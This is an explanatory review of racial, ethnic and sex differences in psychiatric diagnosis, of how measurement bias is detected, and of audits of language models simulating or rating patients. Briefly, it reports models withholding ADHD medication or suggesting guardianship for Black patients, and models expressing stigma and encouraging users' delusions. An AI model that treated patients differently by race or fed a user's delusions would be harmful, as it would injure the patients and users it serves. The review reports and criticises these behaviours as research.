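After adjustment for age and sex, schizophrenia was 9.1 times as common in African-Caribbean people as in White British people, and mania was 8.0 times as common. If doctors had simply been mistaking mania for schizophrenia, mania should have looked unusually rare among African-Caribbean people. Reclassifying their schizophrenia cases above the White British rate as psychotic mood disorders would only move the gap from one psychosis to another. Those disorders would then affect about 91 African-Caribbean people per 100,000 each year, compared with 5.8 White British people.

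Errors in the population figures can't explain much of the difference either. Censuses tend to miss young Black men, which makes rates in that group look too high. But the overall rate was 6.7 times as high, so the census would have had to miss about 85% of African-Caribbean residents to account for the whole difference.

AESOP did less to guard against errors that arose before the panels met. Each panel included the researcher who had assessed the patient and written the summary. If that researcher mistook a religious experience or a justified fear of the police for a delusion, the other members might never have found out. The study also counted only people who reached mental health services, and different groups may get there by different routes. *Prevalence of psychosis in black ethnic minorities in Britain* contrasts the clinical studies with an earlier national survey that visited people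 at home. Household surveys don't depend on how people reach care, but they find very few people with psychosis and miss anyone in hospital or prison.

A high rate also doesn't show what caused it. The case for adversity rests partly on ruling out other explanations. In *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups*, Oduola, Das-Munshi and colleagues (2021) point out that people of the same heritage generally have lower rates in the countries their families came from. They counted new cases in south London about a decade after AESOP and found that the rate for Black Caribbean people had fallen from 6.7 to 2.8 times the White British rate. The rate for Black African people had hardly changed, from 4.1 to 3.5 times. Genes can't change that fast, but living conditions and doctors' habits can. The earlier figures also cover all three AESOP areas rather than London alone,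 so part of the change may come from comparing different areas.

In the United States, surveys have asked people directly about psychotic experiences such as hearing voices, so psychiatrists' prejudice cannot have produced the answers. *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024) cites national surveys of 16,423 people in which 15.3% of Black and 9.7% of White respondents reported such experiences. Across 15 studies, the average difference between Black and White respondents was 0.23 standard deviations. (The abstract gives 0.10, but in the table of results that is the difference between Black and Asian people.)

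The survey questions themselves could have produced the difference, however. On one screening questionnaire that van der Ven and colleagues discuss, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis scored at least as high as people who were. Also, most people who report a psychotic experience never develop schizophrenia. The surveys make it less likely that misdiagnosis explains the whole American gap, but they can't show how much of the gap it does explain.

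### Negative language in emergency notes

In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026) looked for clinicians' bias in the wording of the first emergency psychiatric note for each of 29,005 patients at a large US medical centre. A language model, Mistral, labelled each sentence as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view. The researchers used the share of negative sentences as a measure of the patient's exposure to bias.

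In their data, 36% of Black patients and 21% of White patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder. Negative sentences made up 28% of the average note for patients with such a diagnosis and 22% for the others. When the researchers added the share of negative sentences to a model that predicted the diagnosis, the model fitted the records better and being Black was no longer a statistically significant predictor.

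The result doesn't show that biased language explains the gap. The researchers also added terms that let the effect of negative language differ by racial group, and negative language raised the odds of the diagnosis more for Black patients than for White ones. With these terms in the model, the separate term for race measures the gap only at one particular level of negative language, so it can lose statistical significance while a large gap remains among patients at other levels.

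A harder problem is that the study didn't measure how ill the patients were. It counts a sentence as negative if it describes a patient as threatening, unkempt or lacking insight, but these can be accurate descriptions of someone with severe psychosis. Valentine and colleagues reply that severity is a less likely explanation because Mistral refused to label some of the most disturbing sentences. But fewer than 1% of sentences were initially unlabelled, and only some of those were refusals. The notes also don't show that clinicians wrote more negative sentences about Black patients. Notes about Black patients were shorter, so the negative sentences made up a larger share.

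### A real gap or a faulty question

Psychologists who design questionnaires have a method for separating a true difference between groups from a fault in one question. They call the fault differential item functioning: people from different groups who are equally ill have unequal chances of giving a certain answer. For a yes-or-no question, or item, this means that

P(yes | θ, Group A) ≠ P(yes | θ, Group B)

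where θ is the severity of the illness and P(yes | θ, Group A) is the chance that a member of Group A with that severity answers yes.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all equally depressed, fill in a ten-item depression questionnaire that includes the item "I cry often". Both sexes say yes to an average of 4.5 of the other nine items, but 60% of the women and 30% of the men say they cry often. The women's average total is then 5.1 and the men's is 4.8, even though the women are no more depressed than the men.

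The consequences are larger near a cut-off. Suppose a score of 5 or more counts as depression, and 250 of every 1,000 women and 250 of every 1,000 men score exactly 4 on the other items. If crying is unrelated to their other answers, the crying item will put 150 of these women over the cut-off but only 75 of the men. The clinic will then miss 75 more men than women per 1,000 of each.

To find such an item, researchers compare women and men who have the same score on the rest of the questionnaire. In the example, the women's odds of saying yes are 60 to 40 and the men's are 30 to 70, so the odds ratio is 3.5. If women reported more crying only because they were more depressed, more of them would also have high scores on the other items, but a woman and a man with the same score would be equally likely to report crying, and the odds ratio would be 1.

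In 2000, Stephen Cole and colleagues tested the CES-D, a 20-item depression scale, on 2,340 older people in Connecticut. Among respondents with the same overall level of symptoms, women's odds of giving a higher answer about crying were 2.1 times men's. Black respondents' odds of giving a higher answer were 2.3 times White respondents' for "people were unfriendly" and 3.0 times for "people disliked me". Some Black respondents were presumably describing how people treated them.

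The PHQ-9 has no items about crying or about other people's behaviour. In 2006, Frederick Huang and colleagues compared the answers of 5,053 Black, Chinese American, Latino and White primary care patients. Some items worked differently across the groups, but the researchers concluded that the questionnaire measured the same kind of depression in all four.

Jay Patel and colleagues (2019) tested the PHQ-9 further with data on 31,366 US adults. They checked whether the items are related in the same way in each group, whether each item's score rises equally fast as depression gets worse, and whether equally depressed people from different groups score the same on each item, on average. The PHQ-9 passed these checks across sex, race and ethnicity, and education. Psychologists call such a questionnaire measurement-equivalent.

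These results are reassuring for anyone who compares average PHQ-9 scores. They make it less likely that one odd question produced the high scores among Black patients in New Jersey, though those patients had a schizophrenia diagnosis and most people in the larger studies did not. They can't rule out a fault that affects all nine questions.

### When every question has the same fault

Nobody can observe θ. Researchers estimate it from the same questionnaire they are testing, so they can only find items that behave differently from the rest. A common way to write the chance of a yes to item *i* is

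log odds of yes = *aᵢ* + *b*θ + *cᵢG*

Here *aᵢ* is how readily people say yes to the item in general, *b* is how strongly the answer depends on illness, and *G* is 1 for women and 0 for men. A fair item has *cᵢ* = 0. In the crying example, *cᵢ* is the logarithm of 3.5, or about 1.25.

Now suppose that women admit to every symptom more readily than equally depressed men do, so that *cᵢ* has the same value, *c*, for all ten items. The formula becomes

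log odds of yes = *aᵢ* + *b*(θ + *cG*/*b*)

The formula would give the same result if all the items were fair and every woman were more depressed by *c*/*b*. The two situations predict the same answers to every question, so collecting more questionnaires would not separate them. The usual tests assume that at least some items are fair, which the answers alone can't prove. If most of the items share a fault, the tests are likely to flag the few fair ones as biased.

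The tests also can't examine questions that a questionnaire leaves out. In 2013, Lisa Martin and colleagues reanalysed a US survey of 5,692 adults and added symptoms that they thought depressed men were more likely to show, such as anger, risk-taking and heavy drinking. On a scale that combined these with the usual symptoms, 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women counted as depressed, and women's rate was no longer significantly higher than men's. The usual questions may miss depressed men. But if men drink and lose their tempers more than women whether or not they are depressed, the new questions overcount depression in men. Deciding between these explanations requires a way to identify depressed people that doesn't rely on either set of questions.

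The problem is worse for schizophrenia, because one clinician often rates all of a patient's psychotic symptoms, whereas patients choose their own answers on a questionnaire. If the clinician sees Black men as more disturbed than they are, several ratings will rise together. Checking them against the same clinician's diagnosis would only make them look more trustworthy.

### Evidence from outside the interview

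Better evidence comes from sources that don't share the interview's faults, such as the course of the illness. People with bipolar disorder usually recover between episodes, while schizophrenia more often persists, so following patients for years can show which diagnosis was right.

But someone also has to judge the course of an illness. In the Cincinnati study, the structured interviewers reported an earlier period of recovery for 24% of the Black men and 50% of the other patients. The experts, who read the same records without knowing anyone's race, reported one for 59% of the Black men and 65% of the others. Dates of hospital admissions and periods of employment are harder to misjudge than a doctor's summary, but they also depend on how well the patient was treated and whether employers were willing to hire.

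Response to treatment can also help test a diagnosis. A patient who stays well for years on lithium probably has bipolar disorder. Improvement on an antipsychotic drug is much less informative, because these drugs treat both mania and schizophrenia. But doctors may never see how a Black patient responds to lithium. In the larger of the two groups that Li and colleagues studied, 26% of White patients with bipolar disorder were taking lithium, compared with 14% of Black patients.

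Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder both run in families, so relatives' illnesses can also support one diagnosis over the other. In 1994, Philip Sugarman and David Craufurd compared the families of African-Caribbean and White patients with schizophrenia in Manchester. The risk of schizophrenia among parents was similar in both groups, at about 9% and 8%. Among siblings, it was about 16% in the African-Caribbean families and 2% in the White ones.

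A jump within one generation suggests that something about growing up in Britain raised the risk. But doctors who overdiagnosed young Black people would have produced the same jump, because relatives get their diagnoses from the same health service. Family history would be stronger evidence if researchers diagnosed the relatives themselves, without knowing their race or the patient's diagnosis.

None of this evidence gives as clear an answer as a blood test. Still, the sources have different weaknesses, so a mistaken diagnosis is unlikely to fit all the evidence. A developer could have experts rediagnose a few hundred patients without knowing their race, then follow those patients for several years. The results would cover only a small part of the training data, but they could show whether a recorded diagnosis means the same thing in both groups.

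### What a model would learn from the records

Suppose a hospital's emergency records contain a schizophrenia diagnosis for 200 of every 1,000 Black patients and 100 of every 1,000 White patients, and that the White patients' diagnoses are all correct. A developer trains a model on these records. The table shows what the model would have learned if each of the three explanations, on its own, accounted for the whole gap.

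| Explanation | Black patients per 1,000 who really have schizophrenia | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians misread mood disorders | 100 | To give mood symptoms too little weight in Black patients, as the clinicians did |
| Questions and criteria work differently | 100 | To treat answers such as "I don't trust people" as signs of psychosis, even where they have another meaning |
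| Adversity makes psychosis more common | 200 | That the illness is more common among the hospital's Black patients |

Each explanation calls for a different fix. If clinicians misread mood disorders, the developer needs new diagnoses from people who don't know the patient's race. If the questions are flawed, the hospital has to ask different ones, because new diagnoses based on the same answers could repeat the mistake. If adversity is the cause, lowering the model's estimates would leave ill people untreated, though the estimates may not be accurate in other towns.

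In all three cases, the model estimates an average risk of 20% for Black patients, which matches the records, so it looks well calibrated. Its AUC is also the same, because the developer calculates it from the model's estimates and the recorded diagnoses, and neither depends on how many of those diagnoses are correct.

The developer could probably raise the AUC by giving the model the clinicians' notes, since negative language improved the fit to the recorded diagnoses in the study by Valentine and colleagues. The AUC would rise whether that language reflected the patient's illness or the clinician's prejudice.

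## What language models have learned about groups in mental health

A language model learns from text that includes psychiatric textbooks and survey reports, but also novels, news stories and arguments on internet forums. It can therefore learn both the correct base rate of an illness in a group and a stereotype about that group. To find out what a model has learned, researchers ask it to diagnose invented patients, rate real interviews, or fill in a questionnaire as a certain kind of person would.

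Studies have found three kinds of group differences in what language models have learned about mental health. Some match good evidence about real people, some go in the right direction but are the wrong size, and some have no clinical basis. Nearly all of these studies used models that were older, smaller or cheaper than the best ones of late 2026, so the results may not hold for newer models.

### 28,800 simulated patients

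One experiment contains examples of all three. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four models to answer the PHQ-8, which covers the symptoms in the PHQ-9 except suicidal thoughts. Scores run from 0 to 24, and the usual cut-off is 10. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, cheap models of the kind a large simulation project would have used in early 2026.

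Each prompt described a person by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, in 120 combinations. Each combination had two versions, one written like a clinician's notes and the other like the person's own words. Every model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 28,800 simulated patients. The models were instructed to rely on how common the symptoms are among people like the one described.

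Keough compared the answers with data from a US national health survey from 2005 to 2018. The published survey data don't include gender identity, and few adults are transgender, so Keough used only the half of the simulated patients who were cisgender (their gender identity matches their recorded sex at birth). Their average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group the survey covers. About 18% of them scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

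Some of this excess may be reasonable. The prompts resembled a visit to a clinic, where people have more symptoms than the general public, and Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain in a comparison with ordinary primary care patients. Depression has also become more common since 2018. The excess is about a point smaller when measured against the survey's 2021–2023 results, but it remains in every group.

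Gaps between groups are better evidence than the scores themselves, because anything that raises everyone's score equally cancels out. The table shows the average gaps in PHQ-8 points.

| Gap | Real adults | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Low income minus high income | 2.02 | 4.75 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Black minus White | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | 0.24 | −0.03 |

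The models got the difference between women and men about right, even though they put both sexes about four points too high.

The models' income gap is in the right direction but more than twice the real size. This comparison overstates their error a little, because the low-income descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and poor adults on Medicaid report more symptoms than other poor adults. When Keough accounted for this, the real gap rose to about 3.3 points, so the models still exaggerated it by nearly half.

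The average for Black patients doesn't show that the models gave opposite results. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored them about 0.2 points higher than White patients, a difference in the right direction but too small. Gemini 3 Flash scored them 0.4 points lower and GLM-4.7 0.6 points lower, the reverse of what the survey found.

A third of a point on a 24-point scale wouldn't affect anyone's treatment. But if a developer uses simulated patients like these to check whether a service has racial gaps in depression, the check will find almost none, because the models have already removed the gap.

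Some differences can't be sorted into any of the three kinds. All four models gave transgender people higher scores than cisgender people, by amounts ranging from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini 3 Flash. A US government survey asked about both depression and gender identity in 2022, but the agency has not released the two sets of answers together, so nobody can check which model is closest.

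### Plausible one at a time

Looking at one simulated patient would not reveal any of these errors. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, whatever other symptoms the person has. Keough found that 97.3% of the 9,590 simulated patients with a score of 10 or more followed this rule. If the models had combined symptoms at random, about 10% would have broken it, rather than 2.7%. Only GLM-4.7's simulated patients broke the rule about as often as chance would predict.

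No clinicians reviewed the cases, so it isn't certain that clinicians would have found them convincing. But even a very good psychiatrist would struggle to notice that such patients are too common. Among 20 simulated cisgender patients, three or four would score 10 or more, compared with one or two of 20 real adults, and a difference that small could easily be chance. If expert clinicians are to decide what counts as knowledge, they need to see whole populations as well as individual cases.

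A single answer from these models is also unreliable. When Keough's prompt stayed the same, two answers fell into different severity categories about a third of the time and on opposite sides of the cut-off of 10 a fifth of the time.

### After a trauma

Diagnostic overshadowing happens when one striking fact about a patient distracts a clinician from the symptoms. For example, a woman who has washed her hands for hours a day since childhood mentions that a colleague assaulted her last year. Her therapist diagnoses and treats post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), although her obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) began long before the assault.

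Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, gave the same case descriptions to 232 mental health professionals and four models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and a version of Claude Sonnet. They tested the models in January 2025. One case described OCD and the other a substance use disorder. Some versions added a serious car accident or a sexual assault that happened after the symptoms began, but no version described enough symptoms for a PTSD diagnosis.

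| Case | Professionals who chose the right diagnosis | Models' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OCD, then a car accident | 64% | 100% |
| OCD, then a sexual assault | 46% | 91% |
| Substance use, then a car accident | 93% | 100% |
| Substance use, then a sexual assault | 84% | 99% |

Llama 3 gave all of the models' wrong answers. The other three models never made a mistake.

The models did less well at rating how likely PTSD was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). When the patient had no trauma, all four gave ratings of about 1. After a sexual assault, their average ratings were between 5.1 and 6.2, about as high as the professionals'. Some increase is justified, since PTSD often follows sexual assault, and more often than it follows a car accident. But a rating near the top of the scale is too high for a patient with no clear symptoms of PTSD.

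The error did little harm when the models chose a diagnosis, because they rated the correct one even higher. It could do more harm in a clinic that sends everyone with a high PTSD rating for trauma therapy.

The models' advantage over the professionals is probably real but less certain than it looks. Each of the models' percentages is based on 160 answers, but these aren't independent, because they came from running four models 20 times on each of two versions of the case. The cases also had textbook answers, which suits models trained on textbooks. Still, the professionals read the same cases, and more than half of them missed OCD in a patient who had been assaulted, a mistake that a model trained on their judgements would have learned.

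### Anorexia or depression?

In September 2026, McCalla, Li and colleagues published a larger experiment in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote 1,152 short case descriptions. Half were clear cases of anorexia nervosa, in which people starve themselves because they fear gaining weight, and half were ambiguous. Each began by stating the patient's gender, race, age group, income and English proficiency, and whether they lived in a city. According to McCalla and colleagues, the clinical text that followed was identical within each matched pair.

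Ten models each gave one diagnosis per case. The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two models each from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral in October 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 in February 2026. They left out GPT-5, which was already available in October 2025.

Nearly every answer to the clear cases was anorexia, whatever the patient's group. The ambiguous cases produced large differences.

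| Patients in ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latino or Latina | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | about 16% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Men | 30% | 49% |
| Women | 18% | 37% |

These models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women, which fits neither real base rates nor clinicians' known mistakes. Anorexia is several times more common in women, and clinicians tend to miss it in men, so a model that had learned either fact would diagnose it more often in women.

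One explanation may be how McCalla and colleagues counted diagnoses. In the ambiguous cases, the models gave women a diagnosis other than anorexia or depression about 45% of the time, compared with 21% for men. These other diagnoses included atypical anorexia and several other eating disorders, so the models may have diagnosed eating disorders in women at least as often as in men, but not always as anorexia.

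The results for Black and Latino patients resemble a known mistake. Many clinicians picture a typical anorexia patient as a thin, White, well-off girl, and they overlook the illness in people who don't fit. The models also diagnosed anorexia less often in poor patients than in rich ones (20% against 27%), as this stereotype would predict. Surveys conflict on whether anorexia is rarer among Black and Latino Americans, because the illness is so rare that there are few cases to count. If it is rarer, that could justify part of the models' lower diagnosis rates for these groups.

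The models were nearly twice as likely to diagnose anorexia in Asian patients as in White patients, a difference that is hard to justify. McCalla and colleagues suggest that the models learned a stereotype of Asian people as thin.

These percentages are a poor measure of the size of the models' bias. Each model had to name one diagnosis, so a model that rated anorexia slightly more likely than depression for a White patient, and slightly less likely for a Black patient, would change its answer from anorexia to depression. The direction of the difference is more reliable, since all ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones.

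It is also unclear which patients got the worse diagnosis. McCalla and colleagues treat the shift towards depression as a sign of missed anorexia. But the ambiguous case they print in full describes a young man who lost his appetite after a stressful event, has withdrawn from people and denies any preoccupation with his weight. A psychiatrist might well suspect depression in such a case, so the diagnosis that the models favoured for Black and Latino patients seems the better one, and White and Asian patients would be at greater risk of a mistake.

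Other phrases quoted from the ambiguous cases describe patients who do worry about gaining weight. The comparison between groups is therefore fair only if each group had the same mixture of cases, which McCalla and colleagues report it did. The ten models diagnosed depression in about half of the ambiguous cases about White men, but in none of the 720 about White women. Even a strong stereotype would rarely produce exactly zero in ten different models, so the mixture is worth checking again in the cases they have published.

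### Treatment advice and stigma

A model can give everyone the same diagnosis and still recommend different care. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* describes a 2025 study of this by Bouguettaya and colleagues. They gave ten psychiatric cases to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to a model called NewMes-15. One version of each case omitted the patient's race, another used a name that suggested the patient was Black, and a third stated that the patient was Black.

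The diagnoses were fairly consistent, but the treatments often changed. When the case stated that the patient was Black, ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that they otherwise recommended. Claude suggested that patients with depression have a guardian to make legal decisions for them, but only when the case stated their race.

No base rate could justify these changes. A person's race gives no reason to withhold a standard drug for ADHD, and depression doesn't make Black people less able to run their own lives. But ten cases are too few to show how often such changes happen. The study also compared Black patients with patients whose race was unstated, not with White patients, so mentioning any race may have caused some of the changes. Chance could explain others, as it could in the audits of general medical questions.

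In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) studied how models treat people with a mental illness. Models such as GPT-4o expressed stigma towards them and sometimes encouraged a user's delusions. Larger and newer models of the time did the same.

A test of diagnostic accuracy would miss this stigma, because a model can identify schizophrenia correctly and still describe the patient in contemptuous language. Stigma can also produce a racial difference in a model that does not use race as an input. Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to have a schizophrenia diagnosis, so if a model treats everyone with that diagnosis worse, Black patients will be affected more often.

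### 880 ways to rate the same interview

Invented cases can't show how well a model judges what real people say. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, used recordings of 189 adults who had filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to an animated interviewer. Eleven small, freely downloadable models read the transcripts and estimated each person's answers. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

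Lin also varied the instructions, the answer format, the scoring method, and whether the input included the interviewer's words. Lin used each of the resulting 880 configurations to rate every interview.

Stable differences between patients explained only 10.5% of the variation in scores, though they would have explained all of it if the configurations had agreed perfectly. The choice of model explained 30.0%, and most of the rest came from the other choices and the ways they combined. When Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews, the figures were similar, at 13.0% for patients and 26.2% for the model.

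Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but they would flag very different numbers of people in a clinic. Out of 100 people like those in the study, 30 would have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. With typical configurations, Qwen2.5 would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

Some choices unrelated to depression affected the results. In one format, the models answered with letters, where A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

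The configurations also disagreed about sex differences. Women reported slightly more symptoms than men on the questionnaire, by a fifth of a standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 16% of configurations, men appeared more depressed than women. In another 14%, the difference between the sexes was statistically significant.

A small gap can easily reverse by chance, so these results don't prove that any model is biased against men or women. But they do show that researchers who compare groups using a single model might have reached the opposite conclusion with a different one. The questionnaire is also imperfect, because some men may hide symptoms on a form that they would reveal in conversation.

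Differences in how people talk could also affect how a model scores them. Participants who spoke more were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. If one group is more at ease with the interviewer and talks longer, a model might rate its members as more depressed for that reason alone.

### What 40 labelled patients repaired

Lin then tested a simple remedy: a clinic could give the PHQ-8 to 40 of its own patients and adjust the model's cut-off until the model flags the right share of them. To simulate this, Lin chose 40 participants at random, kept the configurations that ranked them fairly well, and reset each configuration's cut-off. Lin then tested these configurations on the other participants, and repeated the procedure 200 times.

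The remedy worked well for the number of people flagged. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two configurations disagreed about a patient fell from 40% to 20%.

Moving the cut-off did much less to settle who gets flagged, because it makes a list longer or shorter without changing the ranking. Even when Lin made every configuration flag the same number of people, two fairly accurate ones disagreed on 18% of participants. If each flagged 30 people out of 100, about nine of the people on one list would be missing from the other.

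For the same reason, a new cut-off can't correct a reversed gap between groups. If a configuration scores men higher than women when the women are more depressed, subtracting two points from everyone leaves the gap unchanged. A clinic could set separate cut-offs for men and women, but 40 patients are too few for that. Forty patients from Lin's sample would include about 18 women, only five or six of whom would have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. There might be no patients with such scores from a small ethnic group.

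The correction may also fail in a new setting. Lin calculated how much each configuration overrated the first set of interviews and subtracted that amount from its scores for the second set, which had a different interviewer and automatic transcripts. The typical configuration then flagged only 23% of people, although 34% had a score of 10 or more. Moving the cut-off to match the first set's rate of depression worked better on the second set, flagging 37% of people.

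Lin's models were much smaller than the leading models. The larger models in the study ranked patients better and agreed with each other more, but they still differed widely in how many people they flagged. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have agreed with each other more than the models did.

### Words that signal depression in White users only

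Before chatbots became common, researchers looked for signs of depression by counting words. One of the best-established was frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which psychologists took to mean that depressed people focus on themselves.

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether language markers of depression hold for Black Americans. They collected the Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores of 868 people, half of them Black and half White, matched for age and gender. White people with more severe depression used "I" more often, but Black people with more severe depression did not. Words about being worthless or an outsider followed the same pattern.

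The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A shortage of Black people in the training data, the usual explanation for results like these, can't fully explain them here. Training on an equal amount of Black users' text made no difference to how well the model performed for Black users. The model trained on their posts performed better on White users, which suggests that Black users' posts contained fewer of the signs these methods can detect.

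Black participants used the word "I" more often overall, whether or not they were depressed, so it is a misleading sign of depression for them, though a real one for White participants. A model that learned this sign from White users and applied it to everyone would tend to rate Black users as more depressed than they are.

Rai and colleagues considered the possibility that Black people don't express depression in language. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argued that the setting was a more likely explanation, because Facebook posts are public and people who face racism have an extra reason to hide a mental illness. They might write differently in a text message or to a therapist. De Freitas also noted that the most advanced model in the study, BERT, was trained only on books and Wikipedia, so newer models might interpret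 Black users' writing better. Rai told Penn Today that stigma could be the reason, or that a model may need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' posts.

Later research gives De Freitas some indirect support. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* studied stories that young adults told about their own lives. The link between depression and language depended on whether the memory was negative or positive. If the signs of depression in one person's language vary with the subject, they could also vary with the listener. The study leaves the question about race to future work.

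### What invented patients leave out

A written case already contains the findings, but in real care somebody has to ask for them. A chatbot that interviews patients could fail to ask Black patients about low mood, just as a psychiatrist could, and an experiment with written cases wouldn't reveal the omission.

Most of these cases also state the patient's race. Keough warns that the results may not apply when a model has to infer race, which it can often do from the wording of real notes.

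Simulated patients are also a poor substitute for real ones because they can leave out severe depression. About one adult in 170 has a PHQ-8 score of 20 or more, the range for severe depression, but none of Keough's 14,400 simulated cisgender patients scored that high. A team that tests a chatbot only on patients like these won't see how it responds to people with severe depression.

Researchers often use a second language model to grade the first one's answers, which adds another source of error. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, had three small models answer questions from simulated mental health patients and compared how several other models graded the answers. The graders barely agreed beyond chance on whether an answer advised the patient to seek care or manage at home, with an average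 kappa of 0.118. For one set of answers, two graders' verdicts gave opposite, statistically significant results about which writing style got more advice to see a doctor, so a study using only one of these graders could have reported either result with confidence.

Newer models may have fewer of these faults. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on written cases, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small ones. Radiology has clearer right answers than psychiatry, so the result may not apply to mental health.

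A hospital could learn more by running a model on its own patients, without showing staff the results, and comparing the model's answers for each group with diagnoses from experts who interviewed the patients separately. It would have to repeat the comparison after every update, even those that seem purely technical. When Lin ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions about the same interviews changed.
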